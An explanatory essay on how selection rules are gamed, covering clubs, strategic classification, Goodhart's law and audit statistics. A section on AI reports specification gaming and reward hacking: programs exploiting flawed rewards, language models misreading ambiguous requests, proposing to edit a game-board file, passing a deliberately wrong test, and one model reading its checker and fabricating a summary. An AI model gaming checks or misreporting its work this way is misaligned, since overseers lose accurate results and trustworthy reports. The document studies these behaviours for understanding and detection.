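# Gaming a selection rule: how search engines, recommenders and membership screens are satisfied without serving their purpose

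## What it means to follow a selection rule and defeat its goal

A selection rule is a set of criteria, written down, coded or learned from data, by which a system accepts, rejects or ranks items. Search engines use such rules to order web pages, recommender systems to choose the next video, and clubs, universities and employers to choose people. The criteria stand in for the purpose of whoever writes the rule. People who want to be selected study the criteria, and some find a way to meet all of them while being what the rule was meant to keep out. Following the letter of a rule while ignoring its spirit in this way is usually called gaming the system.

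In *Gaming the System*, a 2021 post on the blog of the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, Robin K. Hill tried to define gaming precisely enough to reason about it. Her example is a club where a panel assesses membership applications against criteria, which the club may or may not publish, and tries to serve goals the club has set by consensus.

### Hill's model of the club

The model has five elements:

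- **R**, the selection rule: here, the membership criteria.
- **M**, the accepted set: every application that the rule in fact lets through.
- **G**, the intended set: the kind of members the club wants, which its designers usually know only vaguely.
- **T**, the adversary (Hill's word is "transgressor"): an unwanted applicant, or somebody acting for one.
- **X**, an application that T has built to lie inside M although it lies outside G. Such an item is a foil.

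Hill borrows the picture from logic, where the models of a set of axioms are the things that satisfy it. R corresponds to the axioms and M to the models. The designers write only R, which determines M, and they hope that M resembles G. The gap between M and G consists of all the items on which they differ, whether the rule lets in someone unwanted or turns away someone wanted. When the panel discovers a foil, it commonly changes R to exclude that application and others like it, which Hill calls refinement.

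On this basis Hill defines gaming a system as the "discovery and exploitation, by an agent, of its unintended affordances" in order "to finesse its intended benefit". An affordance is something that an object allows its user to do. The definition requires someone who acts, so an unsuitable applicant who gets through by luck is an error of the rule, not a case of gaming. It also requires the designers to have had an intention, because otherwise there is nothing to thwart.

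Hill excludes several related activities from the definition. Spam and phishing are frauds that exploit social habits and do not take place within a single system. Outwitting an opponent at chess does not count either, because players of a game are open adversaries who make visible moves in a context they all understand. Hill also excludes crime and malicious hacking. She calls what remains opportunism, where the person may only be trying to get something done and may not know what the system is for. Rule-keeping is a more useful test than malice, because a panel cannot see motives, and a spiteful applicant whose papers are in order gives it the same trouble as a merely ambitious one.

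### Where a rule leaves room for gaming

Some rules seem to leave no room for gaming. Hill's example is a bar that sells a cocktail to anyone who has reached a minimum age and can pay. The bar wants to serve everyone who meets these conditions, so M and G coincide, and a customer can get a drink against the bar's wishes only by breaking the rule, for instance with a borrowed identity card. Suppose the bar then also requires customers to be sober. An identity card doesn't show sobriety, so the bartender now has to judge it from speech and bearing, and a drunk customer can stand up straight for the half minute it takes to order. He gets the drink that the new requirement was meant to deny him, without lying or showing a false document.

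A breathalyser would narrow this gap without removing it. The law professors Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) point out in *The Algorithm Game* that alcohol in the breath or blood is a very close substitute for impairment but not the same thing. They call the quality a decision-maker cares about the key characteristic. For a lender it is the borrower's future ability to pay; for an admissions officer it might be some mix of intelligence and later success. Nobody can observe it directly, so the decision-maker uses proxies, which are measurable features that have correlated with it in the past. The one alternative, on their account, is to pool the candidates and use a queue or a lottery. Human judges have the same problem, since an interviewer's instinct also relies on outward signs. But software applies the same model to everyone, which makes it easier to game systematically.

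Hill's case is clear-cut only if the bar's goal is no wider than its two criteria. If the age limit is meant to keep alcohol away from minors, an adult who buys a cocktail and hands it to a sixteen-year-old has met both criteria and defeated the goal, even if he has also broken another law. Whether anyone can game a rule therefore depends on both the rule and its goal, and a rule may seem impossible to game only because its owner has never said what it is for.

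### Gaming, fraud, improvement and honest surprise

Bambauer and Zarsky define gaming as a deliberate change that alters an algorithm's estimate without altering the key characteristic being estimated. They imagine an algorithm that estimates a person's health from food purchases and data from a Fitbit activity tracker. A customer who starts to exercise and eat well raises the estimate by becoming healthier, so she has not gamed the algorithm. A customer who buys carrots without eating them and straps the tracker to his dog while he watches television raises only the estimate. The first customer's change is an improvement, and may well be what the designers hoped their rule would encourage.

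They use the word more broadly than Hill does, to include lying and rule-breaking, such as reporting a false income on a tax return or Volkswagen's use of software that misreported emissions during inspections. The narrower sense is more useful to a rule-writer, because checking the facts can catch a false statement but not a foil, in which the facts are true. The line between the two is not sharp, though. Bambauer and Zarsky leave open whether the tracker on the dog is a false input, because the scheme assumes that it measures the customer, or a correct record of real steps.

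Suppose Hill's club wants members who will help run its events, and its rule requires applicants to volunteer at ten events, with signed attendance sheets as proof. Four applicants could all reach ten and still differ in whether they followed the rule and whether they serve its goal.

| What the applicant does | Keeps to the rule? | Inside the intended set? | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forges the attendance sheets | No | No | Fraud |
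| Signs in at ten events and leaves each after five minutes | Yes | No | Gaming |
| Reads the rule, starts to volunteer and becomes a reliable helper | Yes | Yes, by the end | Improvement |
| Earns the ten by running the events' website at night, a kind of help the panel had never considered | Yes | Yes | Honest surprise |

Hill wants to protect the honest surprise, so she excludes from gaming the "naive achievement of results by unanticipated benign means". To the panel, this can look much like the five-minute visitor, since both meet the criterion in a way its writers did not foresee. Only a judgement about G separates them, and a panel that refines its rule against everything unexpected will shut out both.

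Part of the attraction of gaming a rule is that it gets people into less trouble than open disobedience. *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning* (Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman, 2021) opens with a child who heaps toys on the bed after their mother says she doesn't want to see anything on the floor when she comes back. In a survey, 260 parents reported on 425 children and said that 60% of them exploited such loopholes or had done so in the past, typically from the age of five or six. Another 55 adults rated short stories in which a child complied, refused or found a loophole. On a four-point scale, they expected the loophole to get the child into about 0.65 points less trouble than refusal, and they expected the parent to find it funnier. These are judgements about families, and a platform or an admissions office may be less lenient. But the mechanism they suggest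 still applies. The child technically met the request and can claim to have misunderstood it, and an applicant who has kept to published criteria has at least as good a defence.

### Three hypotheses

Hill goes on to three "worrisome hypotheses" about the model:

1. For any G, however much the designers refine R to limit M, there will still be some X that is in M and not in G. It is always possible to construct a foil.
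2. For any G, however much they refine R to expand M, there will still be some X that is in G and not in M. The rule will reject some good prospects.
3. If R is known, any prospect carries a rich enough set of contextual data to construct a model of G, however constrained the system. By editing various facts, with R as a guide and shrewd guesses about G, someone can generally produce an X that the rule accepts and that is "technically" in G, although the designers "recoil in dismay" at it.

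In plainer terms, Hill says that any programmed selection is open to mischief, that designers will discard desirable members they had not thought of, and that, where the system is transparent and the goal does not discriminate, anybody can use a bot to get into the club without lying. The bot would treat the exact criteria as constraints and then either acquire the missing credential or distort some feature of the applicant's context. "Distort" is hard to reconcile with "without lying". An applicant who really acquires a credential has followed the rule, but misdescribing his circumstances would not count as gaming under Hill's definition.

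The first hypothesis claims that some unwanted item always remains inside M, which could be true of a rule that nobody is trying to beat. It also makes the stronger claim that somebody could construct such an item on purpose, and this is the claim that should worry a rule-writer. The third hypothesis changes the meaning of G. A foil lies outside the intended set in the first hypothesis, but in the third it lies inside, at least as far as anyone has managed to describe that set, and the designers learn from their dismay that the description was wrong.

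Hill does not claim to have proved any of this. She asks whether the hypotheses can "be established or denied", and the answer depends on what refinement can achieve and what drawbacks it has. Legal scholars Cofone and Strandburg (2019) offer an early dissent on the third hypothesis, arguing that people can game a decision-making algorithm only in a narrow range of situations, even when its operator discloses a good deal about it.

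### The club in numbers

Suppose that 1,000 people apply and that the club would want 300 of them if it knew everything about them. The rule admits 270 of the 300 and also 70 others, so the club has 340 new members, of whom 79% are wanted. The 70 are ordinary errors rather than foils, because nobody built their applications to deceive the rule. The 30 wanted applicants whom the rule turned away are also ordinary errors.

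Next, 200 of the rejected applicants learn the rule and rearrange their applications to satisfy it. The club wants none of these 200, though none of them lies. Membership rises to 540 and the wanted share falls to 50%. The panel notices a pattern and refines the rule. The new criterion removes 150 of the 200, but it also removes 30 wanted members who show the same pattern. The share recovers to 67%.

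| Stage | Accepted | Wanted among them | Share wanted | Wanted but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 340 | 270 | 79% | 30 |
| 200 rejected applicants learn the rule | 540 | 270 | 50% | 30 |
| Refined rule | 360 | 240 | 67% | 60 |

Refinement has reduced the gap, counting errors in both directions, from 300 people to 180, which is still above the original 100. The club also now turns away twice as many wanted applicants as it did at first. The panel gave up one wanted member for every five foils it removed, so the refinement was worthwhile if losing a wanted member does less than five times the harm of admitting a foil.

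A real panel would see only the number of acceptances, so it might take a jump from 340 to 540 as a sign of a good year for recruitment, and it could be right. If 80 of the 200 additional people had really changed and become people the club wants, acceptances would still be 540, but 65% of those accepted would be people the club wants. A refinement aimed at everyone who had studied the rule would then reject those 80 along with the foils.

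### Goodhart's law and its four varieties

The club's problem is an example of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. The popular version is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Goodhart's Law*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, which often covers AI, illustrates this with a story about a Soviet factory that was graded on the number of shoes it made, so it made large numbers of tiny ones.

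In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms that the law covers. They imagine a regulator who cannot observe the goal and therefore admits every state of affairs whose score on some proxy reaches a threshold. This is a selection rule, and the club can illustrate each mechanism if its panel ranks applicants by how many events they have attended.

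In the **regressional** case, the score equals true quality plus noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for lucky noise. If applicants are scored on events attended, some score high because they are eager to help and others because they have free weekends. If eagerness and luck are independent, vary equally and are normally distributed, applicants who score 20 points above the mean are, on average, only 10 points above it in eagerness. This happens even when nobody behaves badly, and Manheim and Garrabrant regard it as unavoidable wherever the proxy is inexact.

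In the **extremal** case, the relation between score and quality held over the ordinary range but fails far outside it. Among people who had attended between two and fifteen events, keener people had attended more, but an applicant who has attended 300 may be paid event staff. The panel may have fitted too simple a relation to too few cases, or the relation may really change at the extremes, as when a wind gauge stops reading correctly in winds stronger than it was built to measure.

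In the **causal** case, the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. For example, a membership panel notices that good members tend to have attended many events, so it enrols every applicant in ten events. Attendance rises but eagerness doesn't, and the panel can no longer use attendance to tell applicants apart.

In the **adversarial** case, someone with their own goal exploits the regulator's choice of proxy. The five-minute visitor is an example. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish an agent who already has a conflicting aim and uses the metric to serve it from one to whom the regulator has given a reason to pursue the metric. They connect the first with Campbell's law, which holds that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more it attracts corruption and distorts what it is meant to monitor. They call the second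 the cobra effect, after a possibly apocryphal story that British authorities in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

Gaming in Hill's sense is adversarial, but a club can have too many unsuitable members without an adversary. The remedy depends on the cause. A panel whose problem is noise needs a better proxy or a second, independent one, while a panel with five-minute visitors has to expect them to study the better proxy too. The varieties also combine, as when an adversary pushes a score into the extreme range because the panel has no experience with scores that extreme.

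### Specification gaming in AI

Artificial intelligence researchers met the same pattern when they began training programs by reward. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and learns to favour those that earn a numerical reward, so the reward function works as the rule. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one of its examples, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face without stacking the blocks.

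*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) treats specification gaming and "reward hacking" as the same thing and sorts the cases into two overlapping groups. In one group, the reward is flawed. A program trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared, and scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race. In a 2021 competition on the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring programs stayed near the entrance killing monsters and made no progress towards the amulet that a player must retrieve. The designers used the score because complete victories are so rare that rewarding victory alone gives a learning program nothing to learn from. In the other group, the reward is reasonable but the environment has a flaw, such as a bug in the simulator. Designers repair the first kind by changing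 what they reward and the second by fixing the environment.

These programs had no adversary's motive. Like the NetHack players that Dharna and colleagues describe, they did not know that anyone objected. They therefore differ from gaming as Bambauer and Zarsky define it, which requires intent. The same structure can arise without intent, because a search process strong enough to find items in M will find some outside G if they are there and score well. More recent work is closer to the example of the child with the toys. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) describes tests in which a language model is told to keep as many gold rings as possible and to comply with a user, who asks for "some" of them. The model can satisfy both instructions by handing over one ring, although the user plainly meant more. The study found that models given such competing objectives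 did selectively misread ambiguous requests. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) separates exploits that a model learns in training from those it produces in use, when the flawed specification is the task somebody has just given it.

An unexpected way of satisfying a rule can also serve its goal. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move, the 37th of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, that broke with what players learn from childhood and proved pivotal. The designers had rewarded winning, which was also what they wanted, so the move was welcome. Krakovna and colleagues place it on the same spectrum as the flipped Lego block and concede that they have no objective way to separate the two.

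### Two layers of failure

The boat race and the club fail in different ways. In the boat race, no outsider submitted anything. The designers chose a score, and the program maximised it without serving their purpose. In the club, outsiders studied the rule and met it. A system that selects among other people's items can fail in both ways at once, because its operator adjusts it to improve some metric while the people it judges adapt to what it selects.

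Suppose the club's owners judge their panel by the fees it brings in. The panel will come to prefer criteria that favour applicants with money, and the club may fill with people who pay promptly but never help at events, even though none of them has gamed the rule. Applicants then discover that a good address counts in their favour, and some rent a mailbox in the right street. If the panel successfully refines its rule to exclude mailboxes, it will be better at finding people who pay.

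The same two layers occur when a video site measures its recommender system by how long people watch. The system may increase viewing time by recommending videos that viewers later regret watching, and uploaders may learn what the system promotes and make videos to match. Banning those uploaders would not solve the first problem, because the system would still be maximising viewing time.

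## Testing a draft rule from the adversary's side

Hill's panel refines its rule after a foil has got through. It could find many foils earlier by taking the draft and working out what somebody who cared only about acceptance would do with it. The work goes in this order:

1. List every feature that the rule uses.
2. For each feature, list the ways an applicant could change it, and ask whether each makes the applicant better suited to the goal or only raises the score.
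3. Estimate what each change would cost the applicant and what acceptance is worth to them.
4. Predict who will find it worthwhile to change, and how far they will go.

Suppose the club's draft awards points for four things.

| Feature | Cheapest way to raise it | Does that make a better member? | Cost to the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events attended | Sign in and leave after five minutes | No | A few short trips |
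| Recommendation by a member | Take a member out to dinner | No | The price of a dinner |
| First-aid certificate | Take the course and pass | Yes | A fee and a weekend |
| Years lived in the town | None | Does not arise | Cannot be changed |

The certificate is the most useful of the four if the examiners are strict, because then the easiest way to get one is to learn first aid. Nobody can game the years of residence, and Bambauer and Zarsky list switching to factors that are harder to change as one of a designer's possible countermoves. But a feature that people can't change gives them no reason to improve. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, therefore reject the goal of making a rule immune to people's behaviour.

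### Improvement or only a higher score

The second step is difficult when real improvement and gaming raise the same feature. A student's test score goes up when she learns the subject, but also when she practises tricks that work only on that test. Kleinberg and Raghavan quote Daniel Koretz's book on educational testing, which distinguishes seven kinds of test preparation. Supporters of high-stakes testing want the first three, which are working more effectively, teaching more and working harder. The other four are reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating.

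In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, an agent has a fixed amount of effort to divide among several actions, and each action raises one or more features at some rate. The evaluator sees the features but not the effort, and combines the features into a score. The agent then divides the effort in whatever way gives the highest score.

Their main example is a teacher who grades students on a test and on homework. Studying raises both marks, cheating on the test raises only the test mark, and copying answers from the internet raises only the homework mark. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each mark, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 3 points to one of them. If only the test counts, cheating is the student's best choice. If each mark counts for half the grade, an hour of study adds 2 points to the grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds only 1.5. At these constant rates, studying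 is the best choice whenever the test counts for between one third and two thirds of the grade, even though cheating raises the test mark faster and copying raises the homework mark faster. Cheating is fraud, but the arithmetic would be the same for learning test-taking tricks.

Now suppose cheating and copying each add 5 points an hour. The student can match an hour of study by cheating for 0.4 hours and copying for 0.4 hours, which leaves 0.2 hours to raise her marks further, so no weighting of the two marks will make her study. In general, the teacher divides the rate for studying by the rate for cheating, does the same for copying, and adds the two results. If the sum is at least 1, some weighting will get the student to spend all her effort studying. The sum is 4/3 in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

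Kleinberg and Raghavan prove a more general result. If any scoring rule under which better features never lower the score can induce a particular division of effort, a weighted sum of the features can too. A rule-writer who finds that faking is too easy therefore gains nothing from a more elaborate formula over the same features. They need another feature, preferably one that real quality raises along with the existing ones. For example, a restaurant can pay for good reviews and pay people to check in at its address, but better food brings in both reviews and visitors. A review site that balances the two measures gives the restaurant more reason to improve its food.

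The theorem assumes that the evaluator knows how each kind of effort affects the features, and that agents respond perfectly and always want a higher score. But applicants to a club usually only need to pass. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) adapts the model to pass-or-fail rules. Its agents invest enough to pass with reasonably high probability, and they may not fully understand the rule.

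The second step should also cover useful things that people might stop doing. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks's account of a risk assessment tool in child welfare that counted a family's history with public services, including food stamps. She argues that families could avoid help they need for fear that using it would get them labeled high-risk.

### Predicting the response

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the third and fourth steps as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule that marks each item +1 (accepted) or −1 (rejected). Contestant sees the rule and may change an item x into another item y, at a cost c(x, y) that both players know. His payoff is the mark minus the cost. Acceptance raises the mark by 2, so he will alter a rejected item if he can make it acceptable for less than 2. Jury's payoff is the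 share of items that the rule classifies correctly, judged by what each item was before Contestant changed it. The model treats every change as faking, whereas Kleinberg and Raghavan allow for changes that the evaluator wants.

Jury moves first, so she has to choose a rule by how well it will work after Contestant has made his best response. The strategic maximum is the highest share of correct decisions she can achieve under this condition, and it can be well below 100%. Hardt and colleagues mention studies that found a high correlation between a child's success at school and the number of books in the parents' home. If a school selected on this basis, parents would soon buy books and leave them unread. If books were free and the school looked at nothing else, it could do no better than to admit everyone or no one.

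Their main positive result concerns **separable** costs, which have the form c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}. In the simplest case, every item has a price, and a change costs the difference between the new price and the old one, or nothing if the new item is cheaper. Going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. Contestant always chooses the cheapest item that the rule accepts, so Jury loses nothing by also accepting everything that costs at least as much. She can therefore rank items by how expensive they are to produce, and only has to choose a cut-off.

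To find the cut-off, the algorithm takes a sample of correctly labelled items and tries each cut-off at which the number of errors could change. For each, it counts the errors that would remain after everyone within reach had moved, then keeps the cut-off with the fewest. With enough examples, the result is very likely to be as close to the strategic maximum as Jury wants. For costs without this structure, finding a nearly optimal rule can be computationally intractable.

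A change can be burdensome to a spammer without costing money. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network for recommending places, half of them labelled as spam. Deleting a link or a phone number is easy but defeats the message's purpose, so the researchers treated such changes as ten times as burdensome as adding words or capital letters. Their rule classified reviews more accurately than a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming, and even when they deliberately gave it the wrong burdens. They simulated the spammers by calculating the best response to each rule, so the experiment shows that the method tolerates errors in the estimated burdens, but not that real spammers respond as the model predicts.

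Most later work has used linear rules, which compare a weighted sum of features with a cut-off, because the best response to them is often easy to calculate. Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026), in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, approximate the best response to non-linear rules, such as neural networks, and report that classifiers trained with their method are more accurate once people have gamed them.

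### A cut-off in numbers

Suppose the club wants people whose true score is at least 60. There are 100 applicants, one at each whole score from 0 to 99, so 40 are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1 to each applicant, and they give up 0.05 for every point they gain without real improvement, so each will add up to 20 points this way.

A cut-off of 60 admits everyone from 40 up. If the club raises it to 80, anyone below 60 would have to give up more than admission is worth to reach it, so the club again admits exactly the applicants it wants. But qualified applicants between 60 and 79 now have to fake points too. Someone at 79 gives up 0.05, while someone at 60 gives up 1, the whole value of getting in.

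| Cut-off | Admitted | Unqualified among them | Total paid by qualified applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| 70 | 50 | 10 | 2.75 |
| 80 | 40 | 0 | 10.50 |

If the club cares only about accuracy, it should choose a cut-off of 80. But a cut-off of 70 removes half of the foils and burdens qualified people only about a quarter as much.

The 20 people between 40 and 59 are foils only because their extra points are fake. If they could gain points only by becoming better helpers, a cut-off of 60 would give the club 20 more good members. A cut-off of 80 would be out of reach, so they would have no reason to try. Work on strategic behaviour has begun to treat gaming and improvement together. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (Naggita, 2026) develops methods for setting targets that people can reach and rules for classifying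 people who can both improve and game.

### Who pays for a stricter rule

In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define **social burden** as the average cost a qualified person must bear to be accepted. In the example, it is 0 at a cut-off of 60, about 0.07 at 70 and about 0.26 at 80. They assume that it costs more to look more likely to be qualified, and nothing to look less likely. Under that assumption, they prove that any rule more accurate than the one that ignores gaming also has a higher social burden.

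They argue that earlier work looked only at the institution's side, and that the best cut-off often lies between the one that ignores gaming and the one that maximises accuracy. For example, when an organisation distributes aid after a disaster, the people who need help may find it very hard to change how they appear in the data, but everyone who qualifies without needing help uses up aid that somebody else needed.

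The burden can also fall unequally. Suppose a second group of 100 applicants has the same scores as the first, but each added point imposes a burden of 0.10, perhaps because its members have less free time. They can add at most 10 points. A cut-off of 80 therefore shuts out qualified members of this group who score from 60 to 69, and those who score from 70 to 79 bear twice the burden of first-group applicants with the same scores.

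The right cut-off is 80 for the first group and 70 for the second, so no single cut-off is right for both. Every whole-number cut-off from 70 to 80 produces ten errors among the 200 applicants, so the strategic maximum is 95%. At 70, ten unqualified people from the first group get in, while at 80, ten qualified people from the second group are kept out. Both cut-offs are equally accurate, so the club has to decide which error is worse. Separate cut-offs would remove all ten errors, but the rule would then have to use group membership. As Bambauer and Zarsky note, US law restricts the use of some immutable characteristics even where they are statistically useful.

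Milli and colleagues prove that if two groups differ only in that every change is harder for one of them, raising the cut-off never reduces the difference in their burdens. They give the example of universities, many of which stop the "tenure clock" for a year for both men and women after the birth of a child. The policy widened the gap between the proportions of men and women who received tenure. The suggested reason is that women still did more of the childcare, while men got more research done during the year.

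Groups can also start from different positions. Using 301,536 US credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid. Raising a lender's threshold would therefore increase the extra burden on creditworthy black applicants. The study uses real scores and repayment records but assumes how burdensome it is to raise a score by one point, so it establishes the direction of the effect better than its size. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) reports that Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan examined fairness in 2019 and showed how classifiers can distribute the burden of modification inequitably.

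### Publishing the rule or hiding it

So far the applicants have known the rule. Bambauer and Zarsky include reduced transparency among a designer's countermoves, along with collecting more data, making the model more complex and changing it rapidly.

Hardt and colleagues don't consider secrecy a robust solution, because information gets out, and people can often infer a rule from its decisions. People also share what they find. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to exchange advice on gaming Amazon's book recommendations. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy creates inequality between insiders who know how the system works and outsiders who don't.

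The cut-off example shows when secrecy helps and when it hurts. If applicants don't know what the club is looking for and so fake nothing, a cut-off of 60 admits exactly the 40 qualified people in the first group, at no cost to them. No published cut-off does as well. But suppose they all know last year's cut-off was 60, and the club has quietly raised it to 80. The club then rejects the applicants from 40 to 59, who pay to reach 60, and the qualified applicants from 60 to 79, who see no need to do anything. It loses half of its qualified applicants, but would have lost none if it had announced the new cut-off.

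Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, find a similar effect in a more general model. A decision-maker judges people one at a time and may change the rule as it learns from mistakes. People can't see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of all the earlier ones, in which older rules count for less. In the worst case, the decision-maker makes many times more mistakes than it would with a published rule. The multiple can grow with the length of people's memories and with the number of starting points from which people can end up looking the same. If each rule counts for 90% as much as the one that followed it, memory contributes a factor of 10.

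A likely reason is that someone who has no chance of passing a published rule leaves their features alone, so the decision-maker sees their true features. Under a hidden rule, the same person may change their features based on a wrong guess, and the decision-maker learns less from the case. But these are worst-case results, and they assume that some rule would classify everyone correctly and that people know every past rule, so they don't apply to a club that has never disclosed its criteria. Shao and colleagues cite other work, including a 2021 paper by Ghalme and others, on people who cannot see the rule and learn by imitating one another.

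Bambauer and Zarsky add considerations other than accuracy. Gaming can increase people's autonomy by giving them some control over the measure others use to judge them, but it also wastes effort on moves and countermoves. In some fields the law requires transparency, so the designer isn't free to keep the rule secret.

A rule-writer can often decide feature by feature what to disclose. The club can safely announce that first-aid certificates count, since people will respond by taking the course. If it announces that it counts signatures on attendance sheets, people will sign in and leave after five minutes. This fits Cofone and Strandburg's view that much disclosure does no harm. The club may gain some time by keeping the attendance criterion secret, but it should plan for applicants finding out.

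### Learning from repeated submissions

An applicant who can submit repeatedly can work out a hidden rule without a leak. Suppose the cut-off is a whole number from 1 to 100 and the applicant can choose what score to present. Seven submissions are enough to find it, because each accept-or-reject decision can halve the remaining possibilities. A system that returns a score reveals more. If the score is a weighted sum of ten features, eleven submissions are enough to find all the weights, one as a baseline and one for each feature changed by itself.

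Applicants can raise their best score by resubmitting, even if they learn nothing between attempts. Suppose every score includes an independent random error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points. Someone who submits the same application ten times and keeps the best result can expect to score about 7.7 points above their true level. With 20 attempts, the expected gain is about 9.3 points. Faking that gain in the cut-off example would have cost almost 0.5. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, except that the applicant resubmits on purpose to get a lucky error.

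The same applies to leaderboards for AI models. Geary and colleagues mention strategic behaviour as a concern in designing benchmarks for generative AI too. A developer who could test many versions privately and publish only the best score would gain from real differences between the versions and from luck. Retesting the chosen version on fresh data would remove the luck and keep the real gain. Before a rule takes effect, its writer should therefore ask how many attempts one party can make, whether it can withdraw bad results, and whether its competitors have the same opportunity.

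### Using language models to look for foils

Adversaries and rule-writers can both use a language model to search for loopholes. The gold-ring tests showed that some models can find a convenient reading of an ambiguous request. Other studies indicate roughly how much this behaviour depends on the instructions.

In *Winning at All Cost*, Malmqvist (2025) described a game of tic-tac-toe to three models, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini, and r1. The opponent was already threatening to complete two diagonals, and the model could block only one. The description also listed files the model could edit, including the one that recorded the board. Across six prompts, o3-mini proposed editing a file in 37.1% of cases, r1 in 27.5% and o1 in 17.5%. No model did so without a system prompt, but the average rose to 77.3% when the prompt described the model as a player who always finds a creative way to win.

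Editing the board is tampering, so these figures don't measure gaming in Hill's sense. Another prompt came closer to testing for gaming by telling the model that it never even considers a move that would make it lose. The models chose to leave the game in 51% to 66% of cases, which satisfies the instruction but defeats its purpose. These were only stated intentions, since there were no real files and the models took no action.

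*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* is broader, with eight settings in which a model can score well by doing something nobody wanted. In two of them, the model has to write a program that passes a set of tests, one of which expects a wrong answer, and it counts as gaming if the program passes them all. In another, a customer-service model must send each customer a link for rating the conversation, and the researchers measured whether it left the link out more often for angry customers than for friendly ones. In a third task, the model has to summarise several articles, but one of the files is empty. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the empty file, read the code that would check its work, worked out that it tested only the format, and made up a summary.

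Every model gamed at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. Some of this was fraud, though, such as the invented summary or a model recording a sale that belonged to a colleague. The models date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026.

The comparisons between models are more informative than the rates. The researchers compared four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had made the second model by training the first with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model gamed more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Part of the increase may reflect ability, because some of the earlier models made too little progress on the harder tasks to have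 a chance of gaming them.

Telling the models not to use the particular exploit reduced the exploit rate for all of them except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. The rate fell almost to zero in the sales setting but changed much less in the programming settings. The researchers expect such instructions to work less well in practice, because the people writing them will not know all the exploits in advance.

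Malmqvist's results suggest that a rule-writer should ask for loopholes explicitly, since a model asked only to fill in the club's form may never look for one. It is better to give the model the draft rule and the goal, and ask for the easiest application that meets every criterion but that the club would regret accepting. Somebody who knows the goal then has to sort the answers, since some will involve lying and others may describe people the club would be glad to have.

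The number of foils found this way is a minimum. Geary and colleagues similarly note that if a method for predicting responses reports only cases that a perfect adversary could also game, its total is a lower bound on how many that adversary could game. If the model finds no foils, the rule may be sound, or a better search may find one.

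## Measuring whether a rule in use is being gamed

Once a rule is in use, its owner can look for foils among the items it has accepted. The number of acceptances is weak evidence of gaming, since the club's growth from 340 members to 540 could have been good news. The owner can learn more by judging a random sample of accepted items against the goal, looking for an unusual number of scores just above a cut-off, comparing the score with an independent measure of the goal, and comparing results before and after a rule change. Each of these methods can miss gaming or suggest it where there is none.

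### Judging a sample of accepted items

The most direct method is an audit. The owner draws accepted items at random and asks someone who knows the goal to judge each one, preferably without seeing its score. Suppose 60 of 400 items fail. The estimated failure rate is 15%, and the margin of error at the usual 95% level is

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points. The true rate is therefore probably between 11.5% and 18.5%. As long as the accepted set is much larger than the sample, its size hardly matters, so 400 items are about as informative for a million web pages as for ten thousand.

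The owner now refines the rule and draws another 400 items, of which 44 fail. The rate seems to have fallen by 4 points, to 11%. But both estimates contain sampling error, and the margin for the difference between them is

1.96 × √(0.15 × 0.85 / 400 + 0.11 × 0.89 / 400) ≈ 0.047.

The 4-point fall is within this margin of 4.7 points, so the refinement may have removed more than half of the failures or none. The owner would need about 1,100 items in each sample to have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 15% to 11%.

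Random samples are also poor at finding rare foils. If none of the 400 items fails, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75%, or 7,500 failures among a million accepted items. A targeted search will find rare foils faster, but it can't be used to estimate how common they are.

An item can fail without anyone having gamed the rule. Of the club's first 340 members, 70 (21%) were unwanted, though nobody had yet studied the rule. The reviewer should therefore record why each item fails and whether it has features that make sense only as a way to satisfy the rule, such as ten visits of five minutes each.

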